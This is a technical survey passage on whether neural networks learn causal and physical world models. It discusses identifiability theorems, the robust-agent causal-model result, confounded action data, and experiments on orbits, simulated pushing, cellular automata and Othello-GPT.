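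The theorem also requires that each observation reveal the whole state. A single video frame doesn't show velocity, and objects often hide one another. In the simulations, removing parts of the observation lowered the score from 0.958 to 0.531.

Recovering the variables is also easier than recovering the links between them. The variables were recovered with a score of about 0.96, but the graph of which variable affects which had an F1 of only about 0.70, where 1 means every link is found and none is false. Across different numbers of variables, most of the links in the recovered graph were real, but many real links were missing.

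On images, A-JEPA matched individual variables better than two other JEPAs in all four control environments. In one of them, a nonlinear decoder recovered the state from the codes of PLDM, an earlier JEPA, with an R² of 0.989, while the matching score was only 0.485. PLDM had kept nearly all the information about the state but had mixed the variables together, and a nonlinear probe alone would not have detected the mixing.

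Actions can also replace the Gaussian constraint in preventing collapse. In *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), a second network has to infer the action from two successive codes, which it can't do if all codes are the same. Klindt and colleagues consider this a promising way to make non-Gaussian variables identifiable, provided that actions can influence them.

### What a robust agent must know

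The theorems so far start from the training data. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, start from what a finished agent can do. Their argument has five premises:

1. The world consists of variables with finitely many values, linked by cause and effect, and the set includes every common cause.
2. An agent sees some of these variables and makes one decision, which a known utility function scores.
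3. The decision does not affect any of the variables that determine its score.
4. The best way to decide depends on how the variables are distributed, so no fixed response is always right.
5. When someone changes the world and tells the agent how, the agent decides almost optimally without further training. It can do this for every local change to any variable, such as fixing or shifting its value, and for every random mixture of such changes.

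An optimal agent's decisions are then enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the score, except in finely tuned cases. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the reconstruction may miss weak links.

The reconstruction relies on the points where the agent switches decisions. Suppose a gardener must decide whether to cover some greenhouse plants. The gardener should cover them only if frost will form, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. With the door open, frost forms with probability 0.8. Someone tells the gardener that the door will be open with probability q, and that otherwise a heater will prevent all frost. The chance of frost is then 0.8q, so an ideal gardener starts covering the plants once q passes 0.625, where that chance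 reaches 0.5. An observer who knows only this switching point can work out the original probability as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. A similar test with the door closed shows whether the door affects frost. The proof then works back in the same way from the direct causes of the score to their own causes.

A passive predictor satisfies the third premise, since a forecast doesn't usually change what it forecasts. It fails the fifth because training makes its error small on one distribution, and nobody tells it what has changed when the distribution changes. The network that predicts lamp Y from lamp X is always right on the records but wrong half the time after an intervention, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A predictor that stayed accurate under every change would have to contain the causal graph, but without further assumptions it could not learn that graph from recordings of one unchanged world.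 Richens and Everitt warn that an incentive to learn a causal model is not enough if the training data don't identify one.

Real agents rarely face changes to every variable. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would still imply some causal knowledge, but less than the full graph. The third premise excludes most robots, because their actions change their surroundings. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to such agents, including ones that see only part of the state. The LessWrong forum post *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model* identifies further assumptions that the original proof leaves implicit for imperfect agents. One is that the agent must be nearly optimal in every situation, not just on average.

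The theorem is also about behaviour, not internal structure. A table listing the right decision for every possible change would allow the same reconstruction, even though it contains no separate model of the world.

### Hidden causes of actions

Actions in a dataset are interventions only if nothing hidden influences both the action and its outcome. Suppose a person operating a robot arm can feel an object's weight, which the camera doesn't show. The operator pushes heavy objects harder, so hard pushes may go with small movements in the recordings. A model trained on these recordings would underestimate how far a hard push moves a light object.

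The path from the action back to the hidden weight and forward to the movement is a back-door path, and it is unblocked as long as the model's input doesn't reveal the weight. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, study language-model agents that operate several linked tools, but their argument covers any model trained on recorded actions. They compare the output of the best possible predictor for the recordings with the true average outcome of setting the action from outside. The squared difference is a lower bound on the predictor's error under intervention. For the lamps, the predictor's answer is 1 and the true average is 0.5, so the bound is 0.25. The actual error is 0.5, which is the bound plus the 0.25 error that even the correct forecast of 0.5 would have.

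More recordings of the same kind cannot reduce this bound. In a linear Gaussian system it equals γ²‖Vμ‖², where γ is the strength of the hidden cause's influence, V describes how that influence enters the outcome, and μ is the change in the hidden cause's average when an action is imposed rather than observed. The bound is zero if the hidden cause has no effect on the outcome or if μ is zero. When one tool's output feeds into another, the error can grow, shrink or cancel out.

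Both theorems on action-conditioned models, one by Zhang and colleagues and the other by Liu, Huang and Shi, avoid this problem by assuming that the noise in the next state is independent of the action. That assumption would fail for the operator who feels the weight. Choosing some actions at random or adding a sensor for weight would break the link between noise and action.

Song and Cai propose finding the links between tools by acting on one tool and checking whether another responds. Suppose there are ten true links, half of the attempted actions succeed and the method detects half of the responses. Their theorem guarantees that 22 independent trials per link will find all ten with a probability of at least 95%. It does not rule out false links, because the rule it analyses accepts a link after a single matching response, which could be a coincidence.

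## Training experiments on physical motion

Identifiability theorems don't establish what a network will learn in training, so researchers simulate systems whose rules they know, train networks on the data and examine what the networks learned. Planetary orbits are a popular choice because astronomy has two accurate accounts of them. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force law both predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law also applies to cannonballs and tides.

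### How the inductive bias probe works

A network that represents the true state of a system should easily learn other things that depend on that state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test called the inductive bias probe. Researchers train the network a little further on new tasks and examine how it extrapolates from them, whereas an ordinary probe leaves the network frozen.

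Their simplest example is a walk along a line of five positions. The network reads a sequence of moves (left, right or stay) and predicts the next one, without ever seeing the position. The test has four steps:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 move sequences, each labelled by the position where it ends.
3. Have the copy label many new sequences.
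4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.

From the left end of the line, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both lead to the second position. A network that relies on position gives them the same label in every repetition, even if the label is wrong. About half the time, it gives different labels to sequences that end in different positions, because the labels are random. One score measures agreement within a state, and another measures disagreement between states. Both are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that gave every sequence the same label would be perfect on the first score and fail the second.

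Two planetary states are never exactly equal, so the test measures how closely the outputs for two inputs match across the repetitions. It compares this result with that of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state.

### Orbits and forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead, than the error from assuming that the planets stay at their last known positions. They then fine-tuned 100 copies on simple functions of the Newtonian state (relative positions, relative velocities and masses). The copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

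A second test used gravitational force. After fine-tuning on 1% of the force vectors along the orbits of our own solar system, the network predicted the remaining ones poorly. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems. To five random samples of these predictions they applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. In the formulas, r is the distance and m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star:

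| Predictions | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The same search found Newton's law every time it was run on the oracle's predictions, so the search itself works.

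Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it built a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and if no short formula fits its predictions, the search for one may return a different bad fit each time. The formulas show that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they don't show that the network contains five other laws.

The oracle also had an advantage. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so the network could not infer it from the positions. The network's only evidence of the mass was two labelled forces from each test system. The oracle's advantage can't be the whole explanation, because Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion does reveal both masses, and the search still returned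 a wrong formula, m₁/exp(r). The scaling of the force vectors in the solar system test also removed the planet's mass.

### Positions on a line and Othello boards

In the board game Othello, the state is the arrangement of pieces on the board. The networks saw only lists of moves, and after training about 99% or more of their top predictions were legal moves. On the five-position line, all of them were legal. The scores on the inductive bias probe were much less uniform. The table compares a transformer with an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a running memory:

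| Network | Line: same state | Line: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, no pretraining | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Pretraining made the LSTM much better at using position on the line. In Othello, pretraining did not change the transformer's first score but lowered its second, so the pretrained transformer confused different boards more often than one that started from random parameters.

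The training objective may explain this. The same moves are legal at the three inner positions of the line, so a network can predict the next move without telling those positions apart. Many different Othello boards also allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues computed the second score separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves, where the pretrained transformer scored 0.46, and for pairs with different legal moves, where it scored 0.63. All five kinds of network scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. Networks fine-tuned to draw the board also made many errors that left the set of legal moves correct.

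Pretraining can teach a network something about the board even when its probe score is low. In another test, networks had to learn which player had more pieces. The pretrained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% without pretraining. The paper argues that networks with better probe scores also do better on such tasks, and reports correlations between score and accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 on three of them. But it omits their signs, and the published scores yield negative correlations of the same size. Much of the negative correlation comes from one untrained network whose nearly random labels differed between almost all boards. That network has by far the highest combined score and some of the lowest accuracies. The probe may still detect whether a network uses state, but these figures don't show that its scores predict success on new tasks.

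### What fine-tuning can erase

Fine-tuning changes the network under study, so a bad result may be caused by the fine-tuning itself. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and tested the network on 50 sets of orbits with changed physical parameters. Force estimates from a linear probe on the frozen network had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. After full fine-tuning, the network's own estimates had a correlation of only 0.05. A linear readout of the raw positions reached 0.45, so much of the probe's accuracy came from computation in the frozen network.

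Internò and colleagues also compared activations before and after fine-tuning, and found that it had weakened the encoding of speed and distance but not of mass. They attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star's mass was always 1. That explanation fits the test on our own solar system, but Vafa and colleagues' symbolic regression used a network fine-tuned on thousands of systems whose stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

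Fine-tuning can mislead in the other direction too. In a simulation of exploding stars, where the pretrained networks predicted badly, a frozen probe for internal energy reached a correlation of at most about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the quantity from the new labels.

A frozen probe shows whether a quantity is present in an accessible form, and the inductive bias probe shows whether the network readily uses that quantity when it learns new tasks. The frozen probe's correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, so it recovered the force only approximately. Neither method shows whether the original orbit predictions depended on the network's representation of the force.

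### Coordinate bins and continuous inputs

Liu and colleagues, whose Kepler and Newton orbit networks were discussed earlier, investigated whether the input format caused the failure. In the earlier experiment, Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random initial code. After training adjusted the codes, the best linear readout of position from them had an R² of 0.86. On a map 100 astronomical units wide, that means a typical error of about 11 units, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. A circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters.

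Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map can't compute distances, and so can't compute gravity. This is plausible but too strong, because the network's forecasts were far more accurate than a map with errors of 11 units would allow. The network must have stored finer positions in a nonlinear form or reconstructed them in later layers.

To see what a good map requires, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on sine waves with different numbers of bins V and training tokens D. The map's error followed a simple formula:

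1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Making the codes longer than about eight numbers hardly helped. Fewer bins give a better map but coarser predictions. Continuous coordinates avoid this trade-off because the input already contains the map.

### Noise in the training context

Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates and found they worked worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up in rollouts. A binned prediction is always one of a fixed set of values, which removes small errors, but a continuous one can drift without limit. When a network trained on exact continuous positions received 50 points of an orbit and generated the next 50, the planet often fell into the sun or flew away.

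The remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the target exact:

loss = ‖r(t+1) − f(r(t) + σε, r(t−1) + σε′, …)‖²

Here r is the position, f is the network, ε and ε′ are fresh Gaussian noise, and σ sets the size of the noise. The network learns to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs, like those it receives in a rollout. The best value was σ = 0.1. Less noise gave too little protection against input errors, and more obscured the signal. For a circular orbit of radius 1, 0.1 is half the distance the planet covers in one step.

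When each input format used its best settings, continuous inputs outperformed bins at every amount of training data. Without noise, bins could do better when data were plentiful. An ablation that changed only the input format would therefore have suggested that continuous inputs are harmful, when the problem was unstable rollouts.

### Two positions or a hundred

Whether a model learned Newton's law depended on the length of its window as well as the quality of its inputs. Models encoded the force almost perfectly only with a window of two positions, and the ellipse only with a window of 100. As the window grew from two to 100, the encoding shifted steadily from force to ellipse.

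A standard approximation for motion under gravity shows why two positions have this effect:

r(t+1) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−1) − Δt² · GM · r(t)/‖r(t)‖³

The first two terms repeat the last displacement, like the naive extrapolator for the ball between two walls. The last term is the pull of the star, where Δt is the time step and GM is the gravitational constant times the star's mass. With Liu and colleagues' time step of 0.2 and a circular orbit of radius 1, the planet moves 0.2 per step and gravity shifts it by 0.04. Pure extrapolation is therefore off by a fifth of the distance the planet moves in each step, and a network with only two positions can correct this only by computing the last term. Because the short window removed every other accurate solution, the experiment doesn't show that transformers would learn the mechanism over another solution that was also accurate.

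The network that fitted ellipses without using Newton's laws was the more accurate one. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu defends this kind of solution by comparing it to people, who can predict a ball's flight by extending its curve without knowing any mechanics.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SmallWorlds*, found a similar trade-off in other simulated systems. A model that computes each state only from the one before was by far the most accurate on several physical tasks over 90 steps, but its error grew exponentially over longer rollouts. The researchers suggest that it could do little to correct its own mistakes.

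Liu and colleagues did not test their conjecture that the force-based network would generalise further. Their error comparisons use the same kind of orbits as training, always with the same star. Whether the conjecture holds probably depends on what changes. If a rocket pushed the planet halfway through an orbit, the short-window network would need only two new positions, while the ellipse fitter would still have old points in its window. If the star became heavier, the short-window network would fail, because two positions are not enough to determine the star's mass and the network would apply the star's old pull. A longer window at least contains enough information to detect the change.

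A network can also recover a law of motion that is not a force law. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a JEPA trained on simulated orbits without physical labels. Its latent frequencies scaled with orbit size to the power −1.4991, almost exactly the −3/2 of Kepler's third law. Kepler's law gives the period of an undisturbed orbit but does not predict how a push would change the orbit.

### Adding physics to the training

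Instead of removing information, researchers can add a training term that rewards the network for encoding a physical quantity. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins and a long window but trained the network so that angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, could be read from its internal state. Across five training runs, the mean squared position error in 128-frame rollouts fell from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units. The rollouts did not use the angular momentum readout, so the extra term had improved the main predictor.

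A control that used a target that is not conserved had an average error of 2.02. The comparison is only weak evidence that conservation matters, because results varied widely between runs and angular momentum beat the control in only three of five.

A model can also predict an orbit more accurately while violating conservation of angular momentum more. In another comparison, adding a module for the geometry of pairs of bodies cut a network's position error from 0.20 to 0.06 but increased the drift in its angular momentum from 0.45 to 0.61 on a common scale.

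In a related test by Christou and colleagues, a JEPA took two video frames of a swinging pendulum and predicted the next 400, with a typical angle error of 0.88 radians. A second version used the same encoder but computed the motion with a learned energy function, which reduced the error to 0.22 radians. The two versions' latent forecasts were identical, so the improvement came entirely from replacing the latent predictor in the rollout.

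Most of this gain did not require the energy function. A network that learned accelerations without one, using the same labels and the same time-stepping method, had an error of about 0.25. The energy function mainly helped keep the energy constant, reducing its drift by a factor of about 40.

### Hidden mass, drag and stiffness

Orbit networks receive coordinates, but a robot's world model has to infer physical properties from its sensors. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built a simulation for this problem called PokeWorld. A robot finger pushes a disc whose mass, drag and stiffness change from episode to episode while its appearance stays the same. Each property shows up in a different part of the motion:

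- Mass determines how much a push changes the disc's speed.
- Drag determines how quickly a gliding disc slows down, whatever its mass.
- Stiffness determines how high and short the peak in force is on contact, and barely affects the motion.

Tan and colleagues trained small JEPAs that differed only in which sensors they received and which they had to predict. All of them predicted future latent states. Linear probes then estimated the properties from the frozen predictor, using short recordings that included contact. The scores are R², so zero is no better than guessing the average:

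| Inputs | Extra prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | none | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | none | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| All sensors, network trained to estimate the properties | not applicable | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

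Stiffness could be decoded from a model that had to predict touch from images alone, but not from one that received touch as input without having to predict it. This is because squared-error loss is lowest when a model predicts the average of the possible futures. Knowing a property reduces the loss only if the property changes that average, and stiffness hardly changes future images.

A further ablation supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues gradually reduced the weight given to moments of contact in the touch loss. The stiffness score fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and finally 0.00, while the mass and drag scores changed little. The inputs contained information about stiffness throughout, but the model kept it only when the loss rewarded it.

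How far ahead a model predicts matters for the same reason. Velocity barely affects the next image, a twentieth of a second later, but clearly affects the one sixteen steps later. In one setting, a model trained to predict only the next step scored 0.30 for velocity and 0.85 for position. Adding predictions four and sixteen steps ahead raised these scores to 0.64 and 0.99. A model trained on three separate next-step predictions with the same total weight in the loss scored only 0.39 for velocity, so most of the velocity gain came from predicting further ahead.

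### Why drag can affect forecasts without being readable

Drag was hard to read from every model in the table, partly because it has little visible effect on a disc's motion during contact. On recordings of free glides, a network trained to estimate drag was almost perfect (0.99). The linear readout from the model that received and predicted everything also improved on glides, but remained far less accurate than the trained network. Yet the same model's forecasts depended on drag almost exactly as they should. Tan and colleagues divided the change in predicted distance with drag by the true change and found a ratio of 1.04, where 1 is correct and 0 means no dependence.

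A likely reason is that a forecast needs the distance the disc will travel, not the drag itself. For a disc with speed v and drag γ, the distance in time T is:

distance = v(1 − e^(−γT))/γ

A disc with speed 0.60 and drag 3 glides 0.18 units over sixteen steps (0.8 seconds), the same distance as a disc with speed 0.33 and drag 1. A latent state can encode this distance directly, in which case a linear probe can't recover drag because it can't separate drag from speed.

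The good forecasts could also come from extending a slowdown that is already visible. A harder test begins when the finger releases a moving disc, so the latest frames show a push instead of a glide. In this test, the same model's forecasts had a ratio of about −0.03, meaning they ignored drag. Missing information may explain part of this result, since even a model given the true parameters reached only 0.55. Still, the result suggests that the model extended the slowdown it saw without keeping an estimate of drag for later use.

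Tan and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in another model, which they trained with extra targets meant to make the three properties easy to read. On glides, its drag readout was almost perfect, yet it predicted that discs with more drag would travel further. For mass, the readout score at the start of a push rose from 0.10 to 0.48, but the predicted effect of the push varied only 23% as much with mass as it should have, and its error did not fall.

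Part of the problem was the training objective for the final prediction. Tan and colleagues froze this model and trained new output networks on pairs of simulated outcomes, one with a push and one without. Networks trained to predict future latent states had an error of 0.34 for the push's effect, on a scale where predicting no effect gives 1. Supplying the true mass, drag and stiffness lowered the error only to 0.33. Networks trained to predict the difference between the two outcomes directly had an error of 0.19.

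However, lower error did not always mean better use of mass. The same change of objective also reduced the error to 0.19 for the model without the additional targets, even though its predictions still hardly depended on mass. It had evidently become better at predicting how a push affects a typical disc.

Recordings from a real robot arm gave a similar result for inputs and targets. With images, arm position and force as inputs, force could be read out from an untrained network with an R² of 0.91 on new tasks. After the network was trained to predict only latent states, the R² fell to −0.16, but it was 0.88 when position and force were added as targets. Unlike in the simulation, training the network to predict force from images alone did not help, and the R² was −0.21.

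## Training experiments on grids and symbolic sequences

A network that predicts orbits can get most of its accuracy by extrapolating motion already under way. Extrapolation helps less with grids of black and white cells, board games and street directions, where changing a single symbol can reverse the outcome. Researchers also know the rules of these systems exactly, as finite lists, and every prediction is either right or wrong.

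### When the most similar example is wrong

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) used a rule for which copying the result of the most similar patterns always gives the wrong answer. The rule updates a row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 if an odd number of 1s appear among the cell itself and its two neighbours, and 0 otherwise. The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three bits. During training, Gray ignored the network's errors wherever one chosen pattern occurred, so the network never learned directly what follows that pattern.

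Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, which leads to 1 because it contains an odd number of 1s. The most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all lead to 0, so a predictor that relies on the most similar examples wrongly answers 0. It would also be wrong for any of the other seven patterns, because changing one bit always changes whether the number of 1s is odd. Gray proves that nearest-neighbour predictors and several other similarity-based methods must fail on this task.

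Small transformers could find the hidden entry only if they had to predict several steps in a row. A wrong value for the hidden pattern spoils the row from which the network predicts the next step, causing errors at cells where errors count. Gray tested this explanation on a wider rule with 32 entries, eight of them hidden. All ten training runs succeeded when the network's predicted probabilities became the input for the next step, over four steps. None succeeded with single-step training, which gave 63.1% accuracy on the hidden entries, about the same as always giving their most common answer (62.5%).

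The odd-number rule was harder, and only eight of 80 runs had succeeded after 50 passes through the data. The others gave the wrong value for the hidden pattern almost every time, as a predictor relying on similarity would. With longer training on the patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Accuracy on the hidden pattern typically stayed near zero until accuracy on the other patterns passed about 85%. These networks therefore behaved like similarity-based predictors first and found the rule later, if at all. Two successive steps of the data are enough to determine the missing entry, so the networks did not have to invent it.

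### A family of 262,144 rules

Gray's networks each learned a single rule. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu study the harder task of inferring an unfamiliar rule from a short recording. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once by the same local rule. Here the grid has 8 by 8 cells, each black or white, and its opposite edges join to form a torus. A cell's next state depends on its own state and on how many of its eight neighbours are black.

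A cell has two possible states and between zero and eight black neighbours, so a rule is a table with 18 rows. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, a cell is black in the next frame if it has exactly three black neighbours, or if it is already black and has two. Each row has two possible outcomes, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible rules. Guo and Liu trained on a random half of these rules and held out the rest.

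A network receives eight frames and has to produce the next eight. If the rule was held out, the network must work out the table from those first eight frames. In about a third of random recordings, the later frames include a situation that never occurred in the first eight. Guo and Liu removed these recordings from the main tests, so the first eight frames always included every situation that came up later.

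A rollout counts as correct only if all 8 × 64 = 512 predicted cells are right. This is a much stricter standard than accuracy per cell. If each cell is right with probability 0.999 and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect rollout is:

0.999⁵¹² ≈ 0.60

A network that gets 99.9% of cells right would then spoil two rollouts in five.

In practice, errors are not independent. Guo and Liu retrained LifeGPT, an existing transformer for cellular automata, on their data. Two of its three runs got about 99.8% of cells right one step ahead on unseen rules and completed 51% and 47% of rollouts. If errors were independent, they would have completed only 36% to 40%. Guo and Liu's convolutional network got 96.3% of cells right. With independent errors, its chance of completing a rollout would be about one in 200 million, but it completed 18.9% of them, so its mistakes must cluster in certain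 recordings. Some of the other recordings are evidently easy, since even a predictor that ignored the observed frames completed 4.1% of rollouts, presumably because some boards soon stop changing.

Guo and Liu then changed one part of a model at a time. Their three main comparisons were:

| Change | Test | Correct rollouts before | Correct rollouts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions by row and column instead of reading order | Game of Life | 39.1% | 100% |
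| Each cell's previous-frame neighbourhood added to its token | Unseen rules | 25.8% | 99.9% |
| Frames generated one at a time instead of together | Game of Life | 42.2% | 99.9% |

### Which cells are neighbours

The transformer that numbered cells in reading order made about 95% of its errors on the 28 border cells, which make up only 44% of the board. For most cells, the left neighbour in the previous frame is 65 tokens back in the sequence. For a cell in the first column, the left neighbour is at the other end of the row, which is 57 tokens back. An encoding based only on the distance between tokens doesn't indicate which distance applies to a given cell, whereas row and column positions do. These positions worked almost as well when Guo and Liu deliberately used the wrong board width to compute them.

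The benefit on unseen rules depended on the size of the network. Encoding positions by row and column instead of reading order raised a four-layer transformer's score from 82.6% to 99.3%. A two-layer transformer scored 17.2% with reading order and 15.8% with rows and columns, so knowing where the neighbours are is evidently not enough to infer a rule.

In a small experiment on continuous motion, Guo and Liu tested whether a network needs to be restricted to true neighbours. They simulated sixteen beads joined in a ring by springs. A network that passed messages only between beads joined by a spring had an error of 0.033. The error was 0.058 when the same number of links joined mostly wrong pairs, and 0.036 when every bead was linked to every other. The network needed access to the true neighbours, but excluding the other beads made little difference.

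### Knowing a rule and inferring one

The convolutional network that completed 18.9% of rollouts on unseen rules was perfect on the Game of Life when trained on that rule alone. Its filters already combine each cell with its neighbours, and training can store the rule's 18 outcomes in its weights. The weights cannot contain the outcomes of an unseen rule, so for every cell the network has to find an earlier frame in which some cell was in the same situation and use that cell's next state.

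The network could have done this, since its field of view covered the whole board and all eight frames. Five times as much training raised its score only to 20.6%. It did hardly better on new recordings of the training rules (22.6%), so memorising those rules was not the problem either. It had not learned a general way to look up an outcome.

Guo and Liu attribute this to a situation and its outcome lying in different frames, and to each token in an ordinary transformer holding only the state of one cell at one moment. They gave each token the states of the nine cells in its neighbourhood in the previous frame. Each token then holds a complete example of the rule, consisting of a neighbourhood and the state it led to, and attention can search for examples that match the current situation. The change added 704 parameters to a network of about 166,000.

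This input shows the model both which cells are neighbours and what followed. To isolate the effect of showing what followed, Guo and Liu trained another model whose memory always contained spatial neighbourhoods, taken from one, two or three adjacent frames. It completed 87.9% of rollouts on unseen rules with one frame and at least 99.8% with two or three. When they also removed the position encoding, the single-frame version fell to 15.6%, while the others still completed at least 99.8%. The versions had the same nominal number of parameters, though some of these parameters were unused.

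Adding layers to the transformer did not reliably improve its performance. Networks with two, four, six and eight layers completed 25.8%, 85.6%, 37.3% and 52.7% of rollouts on unseen rules. At each of the two largest sizes, one run in three never did better than the predictor that ignored the observed frames. A specially built transformer that stored each situation with its outcome was perfect in every run, with only 2,625 parameters.

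Before training, Guo and Liu recorded two predictions: that the ordinary transformer would stay near zero on unseen rules, and that larger versions would do better. Both were wrong. The four-layer network reached 85.6%, so attention can learn to pair situations with outcomes without the added structure, though the structure made this learning reliable.

### When the recording lacks the answer

Looking up past examples works only if a matching example exists. In a harder test, the network had to predict the outcome of a situation that had never occurred in the observed frames. Under every rule in this test, black and white cells with the same number of black neighbours had opposite outcomes if that number was three or four. A network could therefore find a cell of the other colour with the same neighbour count and reverse its outcome. Copying the most similar example gave the wrong answer,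 as it did with Gray's hidden pattern.

The transformer with 2,625 parameters scored perfectly on the ordinary test but completed only 42.2% of these rollouts. A version that read its memory four times instead of once completed 99.5%, after training that gave extra weight to the relevant cells. Such recordings arise naturally only about once in 5,000, so Guo and Liu made them a tenth of the training data. Models may also acquire this kind of knowledge from pretraining on other material. *CellARC* (2025), a benchmark for inferring cellular automaton rules from partial observations, offers this explanation for GPT-5's advantage on its hardest cases.

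### Settling one frame before the next

A network can also contain the right rule and still produce wrong rollouts. Guo and Liu found an example in a diffusion model, which generates frames by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. Video diffusion models often generate all the frames together. Guo and Liu trained one on the Game of Life and ran it two ways, with the same weights and number of network calls. When the model generated all eight frames together, 42.2% of rollouts were correct. When it finished each frame and kept it fixed before starting the next, 99.9% were correct.

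When the model generated the frames together, its predictions were almost always correct up to the fourth frame and then correct only about half the time. The weights were the same in both cases, so a failure to learn the rule can't explain the difference. In the Game of Life, the fifth frame depends on the exact fourth frame, which is still changing while the model generates both.

The same comparison on simulated billiards, with balls that moved at constant velocity, gave 99.2% and 100%. A ball's position several frames ahead follows directly from its current position and velocity, so the model can predict it without working out the frames in between. The weakness therefore doesn't show up in worlds that permit extrapolation. Generating the frames in order didn't help with unseen rules, however. On those, this model completed about 16% of rollouts when it generated the frames together and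 11% when it generated them in order.

### Transformers that found the rule unaided

*Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from transformers without any built-in information about neighbours. The two-layer networks learned a separate code for each position in the sequence. On held-out deterministic rules, they predicted at least 99.99% of the cells in their rollouts correctly, both for single rows of cells and for two-dimensional grids. When the rules were random, so that a neighbourhood determined only the probability of each outcome, their forecasts were very close to the best possible.

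Kazemian and colleagues prove that two layers are enough for this task. The first layer gathers the states of a cell's neighbours, which are scattered through the sequence. The second finds earlier cells with the same neighbourhood and averages what followed them. The trained networks seem to use this method. Blocking attention to the cells it relies on reduced accuracy, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen cells had little effect.

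Guo and Liu made these same two steps easier by changing the inputs. The two studies agree on what a network has to do but not on whether it learns to do it in training without help. The stricter scoring can't fully explain the disagreement, because with 99.99% accuracy per cell and independent errors, 95% of 512-cell rollouts would still be perfect. In Kazemian and colleagues' two-dimensional rules, a cell's next state depends on five cells instead of nine, and they designed their networks to match their theory. Either difference could matter, and so could differences in training. Guo and Liu's title is too broad in any case, because they observed the failures only with particular networks and training budgets.

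### Reading a world from lists of moves

A network trained on cellular automata sees the whole state of the world, but in other experiments the network gets only a list of moves and has to reconstruct the state, if it uses one at all. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on the moves of 20 million randomly played games of Othello. Only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves still predicted illegal moves in only 0.02% of cases.

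A nonlinear probe trained on one layer of Othello-GPT misclassified 1.7% of board squares, compared with 26.2% for the same layer of an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, and the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced these errors to the labels. The network encodes a disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white, and a linear probe works when the labels do the same. A probe can therefore fail because its labels don't match the way the network encodes a quantity.

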